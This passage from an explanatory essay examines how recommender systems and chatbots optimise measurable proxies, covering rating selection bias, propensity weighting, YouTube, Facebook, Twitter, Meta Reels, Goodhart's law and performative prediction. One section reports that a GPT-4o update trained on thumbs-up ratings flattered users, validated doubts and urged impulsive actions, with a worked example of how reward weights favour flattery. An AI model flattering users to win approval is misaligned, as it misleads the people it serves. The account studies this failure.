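The researchers also asked people how often they rate songs they love, hate or feel neutral about. People reported rating neutral songs least, with only 37 per cent answering "very often", compared with 78 per cent for songs they hate and 94 per cent for songs they love. These answers also suggest that low ratings were scarce largely because listeners heard few songs they disliked. They said they readily rated songs they hated, but they could steer their stations towards songs they liked.

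Such gaps affect the testing of a recommender as well as its training. Engineers test the model on held-back ratings from the same lopsided selection, so it can pass and still be badly wrong about the items people avoided. Usually, far more ratings are missing than observed. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) describes a Yahoo! data set in which 15,400 listeners gave about 300,000 ratings to 1,000 songs, covering about 2 per cent of the possible listener-song pairs.

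Statisticians have a partial remedy, inverse-propensity weighting, which *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied to recommenders. The propensity of a rating is the probability that it would turn up in the data. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) sets out the estimate in this form:

average error = (1/N) Σ (error / propensity)

N is the number of all pairs of user and item, rated or not, while the sum covers only the rated pairs. A rating with a one in ten chance of appearing counts ten times when it does appear, so it also represents nine similar ratings that are missing.

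The same arithmetic corrects an average rating. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 listeners would give a song five stars and the other 800 would give it one, so the true average is 1.8. If half of the first group and 5 per cent of the second rate it, the data contains 100 fives and 40 ones, with an average of 3.9. Dividing each count by its group's propensity to rate, 0.5 or 0.05, recovers the 200 fives and 800 ones, which brings the average back to 1.8.

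But engineers have to estimate those propensities. If they put one at 10 per cent when the true figure is 5, they will count only 400 of the 800 people who dislike the song. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes checking propensities for selection and exposure bias as an open problem. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) adds that the weighted estimates vary a great deal, which is expected when a single rare rating may count a thousand times. Weighting also cannot correct for a video that the service never shows to people like Ruth, because its propensity is zero.

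Even exact weights could only help the service estimate how long Ruth would watch river documentaries if offered them, not how much she would like them.

### A taste with no column

A recommender can fail even when every click is sincere, if people choose by a property that its features leave out. Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022), in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, call this representational incompleteness and study it by simulation. Their recommender serves a single viewer and sorts films into 100 categories. In each round it offers 20 items, mostly from the categories with the best record of clicks, but includes some random choices to discover others. The method works when the viewer's clicks reflect how much he likes each category. When the best possible list would earn 15 clicks on average, the recommender came close to that after about 1,000 rounds, but few real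 viewers would wait that long.

The researchers then simulated a viewer whose taste cuts across the program's categories. For example, he likes films from Spain, Mexico and Colombia, but the program sorts films into genres such as drama, comedy and thriller. He likes half the films in every category and clicks on exactly those, so his clicks measure his satisfaction perfectly. This version of the program raises a category's score with every click and offers more of that category. But he never watches a film twice, so each click on a drama leaves one fewer drama he would like, while the program increases the share of dramas it offers. A recommender that ignored his clicks and picked categories at random satisfied him more than this program did. When the researchers replaced every film on the list after each round, so that the supply no longer ran out, the learning program still did no better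 than random choice.

*When proxy-driven learning is no better than random* also describes a viewer who likes only category 90 but doesn't know what it is called. He works down each list, clicking on items until he finds one he likes, and the program counts every click as a success. Categories that appear earlier in the list get perfect scores and push category 90 off the list, until he clicks on all 20 items and likes none of them. The program then records complete satisfaction while the viewer's actual satisfaction approaches zero. A random list would include category 90 one time in five.

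Zobel and his co-authors conclude that such a system cannot detect its own failure. That is true of the program, but its engineers could detect the failure from clicks for only one of the two viewers. For the man who likes Spanish films, they could show random lists to some users and find that these earned as many clicks as the learned ones. For the man who likes category 90, the same comparison would favour the worse program, because he clicks most when a list contains nothing for him. Somebody would have to ask him or watch him to find the error.

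The simulations leave out other viewers, which makes the problem harder than it often is in practice. If thousands of people watch the same Spanish, Mexican and Colombian films, collaborative filtering can detect their shared taste from the overlap in their records, without anyone naming it. Zobel and colleagues accept that engineers can repair any particular gap once they know about it, but they argue, as Smith does, that some gap will always remain.

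This does not establish that the remaining gaps usually do much harm. In what the researchers call a more realistic case, the man who clicks until he finds something has four favourite categories instead of one. The program offers only one of the four and satisfies him 88 per cent of the time, whereas the best list would satisfy him 99.8 per cent of the time. The researchers' own figures imply that a random list would satisfy him less than half the time, because it would include each of his favourite categories only one time in five, although they say that random lists would do better than the program here too.

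### When is behaviour better evidence than an answer?

*The Inversion Problem* reports that its authors struggled to think of cases in which behaviour transparently reflects a mental state. But they drew many of their examples from research on cognitive biases, which looks for cases where people act against their own preferences, so their difficulty is weak evidence of how often people do this. They also grant that automatic behaviour generally serves people well. Where the environment is fairly predictable and people have had practice, a quick response can be better than a considered one. The smart pantry is right about the milk, for example. Similarly, if Ruth has chosen the same weather forecast every morning for a year, and could see the alternatives, the engineers don't need a theory of her mind to keep it near the top of the page.

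Behaviour is also better evidence when it takes some thought. In the model of the viewer in two minds, system 1 can keep her watching, but only system 2 decides whether to open the app. The company can therefore infer from her return the next day that she expects to gain from the visit, which it can't infer from a long session. Engineers can also learn from disagreements between kinds of behaviour. If many people click on a story but few read to the end, the headline was probably what attracted them.

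A partial correction to click data can still be useful. People tend to click on the top search results even when better ones appear lower down, and researchers measured this "position bias" by tracking users' eyes. Search engines could then discount clicks that a result got because of its place on the page, without having to work out everything the searcher was thinking.

Two choices by the same person sometimes conflict. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied the records of an Australian DVD rental service and found that customers kept documentaries and other worthy films longer than action films. Ordering the documentary was the more deliberate choice, but customers then put off watching it. A company that went only by its customers' considered wishes would send them many discs that they would leave unwatched.

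Asking people directly can be even less reliable. They may give the answer that makes them look good, which is why Agan and colleagues had to defend relying on their participants' stated wishes. Political scientists who compare surveys with official records regularly find people who say they voted but did not, and in those cases the record of what people did is better evidence than what they said. People may also lack the words for what they want. The man who likes category 90 recognizes it whenever he sees it but could not name it in a questionnaire.

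Like ratings, answers come from a selected sample. The LaunchCast listeners joined the study by following a link in their player, and those who ignored it may have had different habits. Ruth wrote to the video service about the quiz shows because she was annoyed, but viewers who are happy with their quiz shows rarely write, so the engineers rarely hear from them.

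## What happened when companies optimised what they could measure?

Real companies have chosen proxies much as Ruth's imaginary video service did, and some have explained what went wrong. The people giving these explanations know the systems well but have a reputation to protect. People tend to write more frankly in documents that are later leaked or used as court exhibits, although whoever selected those documents usually had a case to make. Independent researchers have less at stake, but they have to study a ranking system from the outside.

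### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

YouTube wanted viewers to find videos they would enjoy. Early in 2011, when the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations, his team judged success by views and set its learning algorithm to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply. But Business Insider reports that users often skipped from video to video instead of finishing long ones, partly because the recommendations were a poor match for them.

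Viewers click before they have seen a video, so their clicks mostly reflect what they expect from the title and thumbnail. Some uploaders exploited this, including the "Reply Girls" discussed in WNYC Studios' *YouTube's Reply Reply Girls and Other Irrelevant Videos*. Goodrow told the programme that people expect a shop assistant to tell them which camera sells best. He wanted something more like customers telling the shop afterwards how much they liked the camera.

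In 2012 YouTube made watch time its target, first for suggested videos and then, as it told creators, for search. The recommender now favoured videos that would increase a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on whatever she watched next. Goodrow later recalled on YouTube's blog that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. In a post explaining the change, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that longer viewing gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

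Switching from clicks to watch time was probably an improvement, since a viewer who gives up on a video after ten seconds has often been misled about it. But YouTube's evidence of success was that people clicked less and watched more, which is what its engineers had designed the new system to make happen. Minutes watched also don't match Goodrow's comparison, because they are like a record of how long customers kept the camera switched on, not something the customers told the shop.

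Goodrow illustrated the remaining gap with his own experience of sometimes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars so that it could measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. Changing the measure took years. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube still had not settled how a metric called "quality watch time" would work, although it used such metrics in deciding how to pay staff and build its recommender. According to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*, the company sends out millions of surveys every month.

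The surveys supplement clicks and minutes watched. In 2026 YouTube's goals for its recommender are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. YouTube's *Recommendations* lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and survey answers among the signals the recommender uses, but doesn't give their weights, so an outsider can't tell whether it would recommend a video more or less often if people watched it for an hour and then gave it two stars.

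### Facebook: thirty points for a comment

Much of the evidence about Facebook comes from documents its staff wrote for one another. The whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed these documents, and Metz described them in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN Business in 2021.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would prioritise posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran its News Feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions. According to the documents, Facebook also acted because people in late 2017 were liking, commenting and resharing less than they used to. Staff had just over a month to build a remedy.

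They called their new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. For the first half of 2018, interactions with a post earned these points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. The Wall Street Journal's version of the weights, quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, gives 30 points for an RSVP but agrees with the other version on likes, emoji reactions and comments.

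Suppose a holiday photograph gets 50 likes, while a complaint about a politician gets 5 likes and 4 furious one-sentence comments. Before any adjustment for closeness, the photograph scores 50 points and the complaint 125. The score depends on how much people wrote to each other, not on whether they were quarrelling.

To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The people surveyed cared more about who was responding than about the form of the response. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a bare reshare counted as much as five likes. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting rather than what they find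 meaningful. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, noticed that the document mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments.

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. An internal note from November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. It did less well in some places. In India it reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by September 2018 the company had identified eleven countries where it combined MSI with more video.

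Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. They quote a staff member who warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

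An internal memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Another, from April 2019, relayed complaints from European political parties, including one in Poland whose social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report from outside the company that found the change had boosted articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

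This evidence doesn't measure how much anger the formula added. Controversial stories attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking, and a party whose messages have become nastier has a reason to blame Facebook. But the parties' account fits the incentives, and Facebook's researchers took it seriously enough to circulate it.

Facebook kept MSI but revised it repeatedly. It cut the value of an angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the value would fall to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. The proposal for the angry reaction mentions a discussion with the communications department about whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable". A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", that Facebook had tested it three times before launch, and that it continually updated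 the formula using research and user feedback.

### Twitter: what people engage with and what they ask for

An outside study of Twitter compared engagement with what users said they wanted. Engagement ranking is meant to show people posts they value, on the assumption that they value the posts they engage with. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Internal experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order.

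For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

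The table gives some of the differences between the engagement timeline and the chronological one:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
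| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how widely the chronological tweets' scores varied. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.24 standard deviations would put the average tweet in the engagement timeline above about 59 per cent of the chronological ones, and a difference of +0.06 would put it above about 52 per cent.

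Engagement was a slightly better guide than recency to what people said they wanted overall, but a worse guide for political tweets, where ranking by engagement increased expressed anger by 0.75 standard deviations. The study shows that a program can increase the time people spend while choosing political posts they would rather not see.

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative timeline by scoring each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for wanted, 0 for indifferent and −1 for unwanted, then keeping the ten highest-scoring tweets. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore show them fewer tweets from their political opponents. This differs from Agan and colleagues' finding on Facebook,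 where more deliberate choices were associated with less bias by race or religion. It suggests that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse.

The comparison with stated preferences has limits. A timeline made of the tweets people rated highest must beat the others on ratings, so only its effects on other outcomes are informative. The timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked by the engagement ranking, whereas a platform could search for civil posts from the other side. The researchers preregistered the main comparison but not this one. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. People who answer questions about every tweet may also judge differently from people who scroll past most of them.

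A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found that the values the algorithm promoted ran slightly counter to users' own, on average. It studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024, with a sample matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. It compared each person's ranking of values such as tradition and caring with how often posts expressed those values. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts scored −0.15. This second score was lower for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

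People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies did not, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Facebook made a similar choice when it gave a long comment 30 points. Writing takes effort, so it can reasonably be treated as a sign of strong interest, but people also make that effort when they are annoyed. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested experimentally whether objections explain the low scores for replies, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

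X has changed its program since these studies, though apparently not in response to them. It published new code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a system built on the same kind of neural network as the chatbot Grok. A further release in May came with a statement, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, that X had removed every hand-designed feature. That changes the program's inputs, but both studies criticised its target, which a company can keep while replacing everything else.

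In a two-month field experiment, researchers compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making them enjoy the platform less.

### ChatGPT: a thumbs-up for flattery

Chatbots can learn from user ratings much as recommenders do. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give correct, helpful and safe answers that people also liked. After initial training on text, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to a request, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

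According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the cause was several changes that had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 for quality and has a 0.9 chance. If quality makes up 90 per cent of the reward and thumbs-up ratings the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.86 to 0.72. If thumbs-up ratings make up 40 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 0.78 to 0.74, even though the quality of both replies is unchanged. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

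Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI could have delayed the update on the testers' word alone, but it decided to trust the users.

OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The trial was therefore a poor check on the new reward signal, because people who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a trial. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on OpenAI's existing tests, none of which measured flattery.

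OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It restored the earlier model, added tests for flattery and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It kept using user feedback but planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

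This is OpenAI's version, and its assessment of the cause was an early one. But OpenAI admits to an embarrassing decision, which makes the account more believable than a company's account of a success. The case also shows that asking people for their opinion does not by itself solve the problem of proxies, because a person can deliberately give a thumbs-up to praise without knowing it was undeserved.

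### Reels: asking whether the video was any good

Meta, which owns Facebook, described a more successful use of surveys in January 2026. It had tried to match Reels, its feed of short videos, to people's interests using likes, shares and watch time, and rules of thumb for inferring interests from them. Meta concedes in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that models trained only on such signals tend to recommend videos that have high short-term value but miss people's true interests.

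Meta measured the gap by asking randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers said that only 48.3 per cent of the videos the old rules classed as a match were one. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that viewers said did match.

Few people answer surveys, so Meta trained a small model to predict how everyone else would answer. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes, such as whether someone will like or share a video. Viewers confirmed only 63.2 per cent of the videos it proposed as matching their interests, and it found 66.1 per cent of the videos that did match, up from 45.4 per cent. The main system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

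In a trial with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. These are Meta's own figures, and a model trained to predict survey ratings ought to improve those ratings. But the results suggest that a company can sometimes please its users more without losing their attention.

Meta reports that every use of the model improved its measures of user retention, which is whether people keep coming back. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, proposes building that aim into the survey itself by asking people whether they intend to return to the platform, to capture "long-term user value". People tend to go back to things they value, but the measure would undervalue Ruth's three-minute video about the radiator, which was useful because she would not need another.

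### When behaviour was a good guide

Meta has also built a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers people's interests from their behaviour and lets them see the results. It was meant to learn each person's lasting interests, using recent activity as a proxy. A language model reads a summary of the activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "Painting". A second program discards any interest supported by too few events in the person's history.

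In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report that 393 users gave 7,261 ratings of the interests displayed, and judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. The system keeps the proxy but lets people overrule it. If someone deletes "Reality TV" from her interests, it stays deleted even if she watches more of it.

Another company survey supports the same conclusion. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes asking thousands of American users of a video platform about topics a language model had inferred from their viewing. Of those who answered, 71 per cent said they were strongly interested in seeing more videos on the topic.

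These results look much better than the 48.3 per cent for Reels, but the questions were easier. Someone can be interested in painting and still dislike most videos about it, or agree that a label is accurate without wanting more of the subject. A broad interest also shows up in many actions, so a single late night of viewing need not change what the system infers, and Instagram displays only the interests it ranks highest. Still, people recognized themselves in most of what Meta had inferred from their behaviour, and they didn't have to write a list.

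### Was the proxy a mistake or the goal?

These companies mostly did not confuse their proxies with the things those proxies stood for. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, so it distinguished happiness from viewing time. Facebook asked tens of thousands of people what they found meaningful, and OpenAI calls its evaluations a proxy for how useful a model is. If Hildebrandt's charge is about what engineers believe, these cases support it less than they support the charge that companies pursue the proxy whatever they believe.

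Social media companies have a simple financial reason to optimise watch time. Most of them sell advertising, and an extra minute of viewing lets them show more of it whether or not the viewer enjoys herself. Watch time is an uncertain measure of enjoyment but quite a good measure of how much advertising a company can sell, so it is a sensible choice for a manager who wants revenue.

A company's choice between two conflicting measures can show what it wants. YouTube accepted a 20 per cent fall in views and gained watch time, so it did not want views for their own sake, but the extra watch time was also good for business. OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which is evidence that it wanted more than approval, although keeping a flattering model might have lost it customers later. The Reels trial does not show whether Meta wanted satisfaction or engagement, because both rose.

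Facebook's documents come closest to showing which aim took priority. The company adopted MSI when engagement was falling, and early in 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions", meaning visits. In that conclusion, meaningful interaction is a means to more visits. But not all of Facebook's staff shared this aim. The employee who wrote the 2018 memo about negative comments said that the financial incentives created by the company's algorithms did not appear to match its mission, and compared its feed to fast food.

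Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions for two American trials in 2026 about the time people spend on the company's platforms. In a deposition played to a jury in New Mexico, he agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" in the company's earlier years, when he set targets for teenagers' time partly to increase revenue. According to Gupta's *Mark Zuckerberg deposition examines Meta’s knowledge of teen social media risks*, he also said the company had moved to other measures since 2017. In Los Angeles, he denied trying to maximize the time people spend, as Block and Sulkin (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning*.

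The plaintiff's lawyer in Los Angeles then produced a 2022 document projecting that average daily use of Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026), Zuckerberg replied that these were "milestones" and not goals, that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against competitors such as TikTok, and that the company now concentrates on "utility and value". The jury found against Meta and awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. Jurors told AFP that Zuckerberg's answers had seemed inconsistent, but that they had concentrated on how the platforms protected young users. The verdict therefore does not establish what Instagram's ranking was built to increase.

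Zuckerberg said of the projected minutes, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." YouTube had reasoned the same way in 2012. The expectation is reasonable, since people do spend longer with services they like. But a manager who relies on it can take rising minutes as proof that people are getting more value, and never have to find out whether she was pursuing value or minutes.

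## How do proxies change the people they measure?

The service itself can cause minutes watched to rise. Its home page determines what Ruth sees first, so it helps produce the behaviour that engineers later treat as evidence of her taste. This is inversion in the causal sense, in which what people do comes to fit the measure. Economists encountered a version of this problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to set policy by numbers they had previously only monitored.

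### Goodhart's throwaway line

Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many chose an intermediate target, a measure of the money supply that they hoped to manage. Each bank picked the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. According to his own account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

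Suppose that spending has long risen and fallen with the total amount of money in ordinary bank accounts, and the government orders banks to slow the growth of that total. Banks can respond by offering customers a different kind of account. The government then hits its target, but people spend as much as before.

Goodhart intended the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation. He thinks it contains the core of a more theoretical argument by the economist Robert Lucas, that people change their behaviour when the method of controlling them changes. He also applies it to the officials in control, who want to be seen to hit the targets they have announced and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

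The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). She was restating an idea that Hoskin had put in similar terms in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). Her version is easier to remember, but it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and makes it unclear what fails. The central banks' figures still counted deposits correctly but were no longer a guide to incomes.

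Strathern wrote about British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under national audit. She observed that an audit of teaching examined the institution's provision for students' education more than the education itself, and argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt describes how this happens with indicators such as publications and citations. Researchers whose jobs depend on their output publish the same material several times with small changes. New journals are started to take the extra articles. Nobody can read them all, so committees rely even more on citation counts. Hildebrandt doesn't think this requires cheating, because people's idea of good research can shift along with the indicators.

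### When nobody has adapted

Hildebrandt says the Goodhart effect occurs "simply" because people respond to the use of a measure. But a proxy can also fail when nobody changes their behaviour, because optimisation selects extreme cases.

Suppose that 20 of the imaginary service's 50,000 videos are eight-hour recordings of rain, which people leave on overnight. Viewers watch the other videos for longer when they like them. An engineer who compares minutes watched with survey ratings for 500 randomly chosen videos will probably sample none of the rain recordings and conclude that minutes watched are a good proxy for how much viewers like a video. The service then fills the 20 places on the home page for new subscribers with the videos that have the highest average minutes, and these are the 20 rain recordings.

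A milder failure affects almost any noisy proxy. Suppose liking and accidents, such as falling asleep, are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the variation in minutes watched. If a video scores 40 minutes above average, only about 20 of those minutes will come from liking. The videos at the top are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. In a 2018 paper classifying the versions of Goodhart's law, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this failure "regressional" and the kind that put rain on the home page "extremal".

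Adaptation starts when uploaders notice how well rain recordings do and add seven hours of rain to their cookery videos. Before launch, engineers could have found the original recordings at the top of a list made from last year's data, but not the padded cookery videos, because nobody yet had a reason to make them.

### A prediction that helps itself come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists answered him in the 1950s by showing that forecasters can allow for their own influence. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when a poll puts her ahead, so that a predicted vote share of p leads to an actual share of 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60 per cent would lead to a result of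 48 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would come true. Such a forecast always exists if the result changes without jumps as the forecast changes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. When an app shows that a road is empty, drivers may fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict illnesses partly to prevent them.

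A feedback loop arises when engineers retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions helped to produce. Let s be the share of the home page that the video service gives to quiz shows, and suppose that their share of clicks is

0.2 + 0.7s

Quiz shows would get 20 per cent of clicks, from people who search for them, even if the page displayed none, and they would get 90 per cent if it displayed nothing else. Each month the engineers set quiz shows' share of the page equal to their share of the previous month's clicks.

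If quiz shows start with half the page, they get 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 of the clicks, so they get 0.55 of the page the next month. Their share rises to 0.585 and then 0.61 in the following months, and settles at about 0.67, the solution of s = 0.2 + 0.7s. If they started with 0.9 of the page, their share would fall to the same figure. The system then correctly predicts that quiz shows will get 67 per cent of clicks, but the prediction is correct partly because quiz shows fill 67 per cent of the page.

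Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use. The model is stable if no other settings would give a smaller error on D(θ), so retraining leaves it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this condition to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. A different model might do better on the data that people would generate if it were in use, but the engineers don't have that data.

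The loop settles because a change in the page produces a smaller change in clicks. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models whose effect on the data is weak enough. If clicks followed 1.2s − 0.1 instead, quiz shows that started with 60 per cent of the page would get 62, then 64, and eventually the whole page. If they started with 40 per cent, they would eventually disappear from it, so a small difference in the starting share would decide what everyone saw.

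### What does the loop settle on?

Ending at 67 per cent need not be a distortion. Suppose 70 per cent of clicks are divided among shows in proportion to their share of the page, and the other 30 per cent come from people who make up their own minds and choose quiz shows two times in three. Quiz shows then get 0.2 + 0.7s of the clicks, where s is their share of the page, and the loop settles at two-thirds, the share that the independent viewers prefer.

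In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a more general version. In his example, watch time depends partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform displays videos more prominently if their predicted watch time is longer. It also depends on a "stable signal" that the model does not affect, perhaps the video's quality. Hardt shows that retraining can recover the ranking of videos by this signal even if the model's influence is much stronger. For example, if clicks depended 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on quality, repeated retraining would still eventually rank videos by quality. For this to work, engineers must keep the predictions from growing too large, either by penalising large ones or by rescaling them after each round.

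But the stable signal is the part of the clicks that does not depend on the model, and that part may not reflect quality. Suppose that independent viewers make only 20 per cent of clicks and split them evenly between quiz shows and everything else. Impulsive viewers make the other 80 per cent, and loud thumbnails win quiz shows some of these clicks even when the home page doesn't feature them. Quiz shows could then get 0.1 of all clicks from independent viewers and 0.1 + 0.7s from impulsive ones. The total is again 0.2 + 0.7s, so the loop again settles at 67 per cent, although independent viewers want quiz shows only half the time.

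The ranking can also go wrong when some videos benefit more from promotion than others. In Hardt's model without a penalty, a video's predicted watch time settles at its signal divided by 1 − β, where β is the strength of the feedback. With β at 0.7, the predictions for videos with signals of 3 and 2 settle at 10 and 6.7, in the right order. If the second video starts automatically whenever it is at the top of the page, raising its β to 0.85, its prediction settles at 13.3 and it overtakes the better video. Hardt recognises that unequal feedback can pull predictions away from the signal. His results are mathematical, so they don't show how strong or how equal the feedback is on any real platform.

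### Making people easier to predict

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that performativity gives a company two ways to predict well. It can learn what people do or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If the video service makes every episode play to the end unless someone stops it, its predictions of minutes watched will improve without its engineers learning anything about Ruth.

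When a forecast influences the outcome, a wrong forecast can score better than a correct one, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows with illustrative numbers. A coin comes up heads 70 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each ten points added to the forecast raise the chance of heads by two points. A forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right and has an average squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent is wrong, because heads then come up only 77 per cent of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183. The error falls because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore more predictable.

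Ordinary retraining would stop at 75. A company that tried many forecasts on live users and kept the one with the smallest error could reach 83 without anyone there intending to influence people. This is one way Hildebrandt could be right in complaining that recommenders partly "make" the preferences they are supposed to find.

### Did recommendations change people's views?

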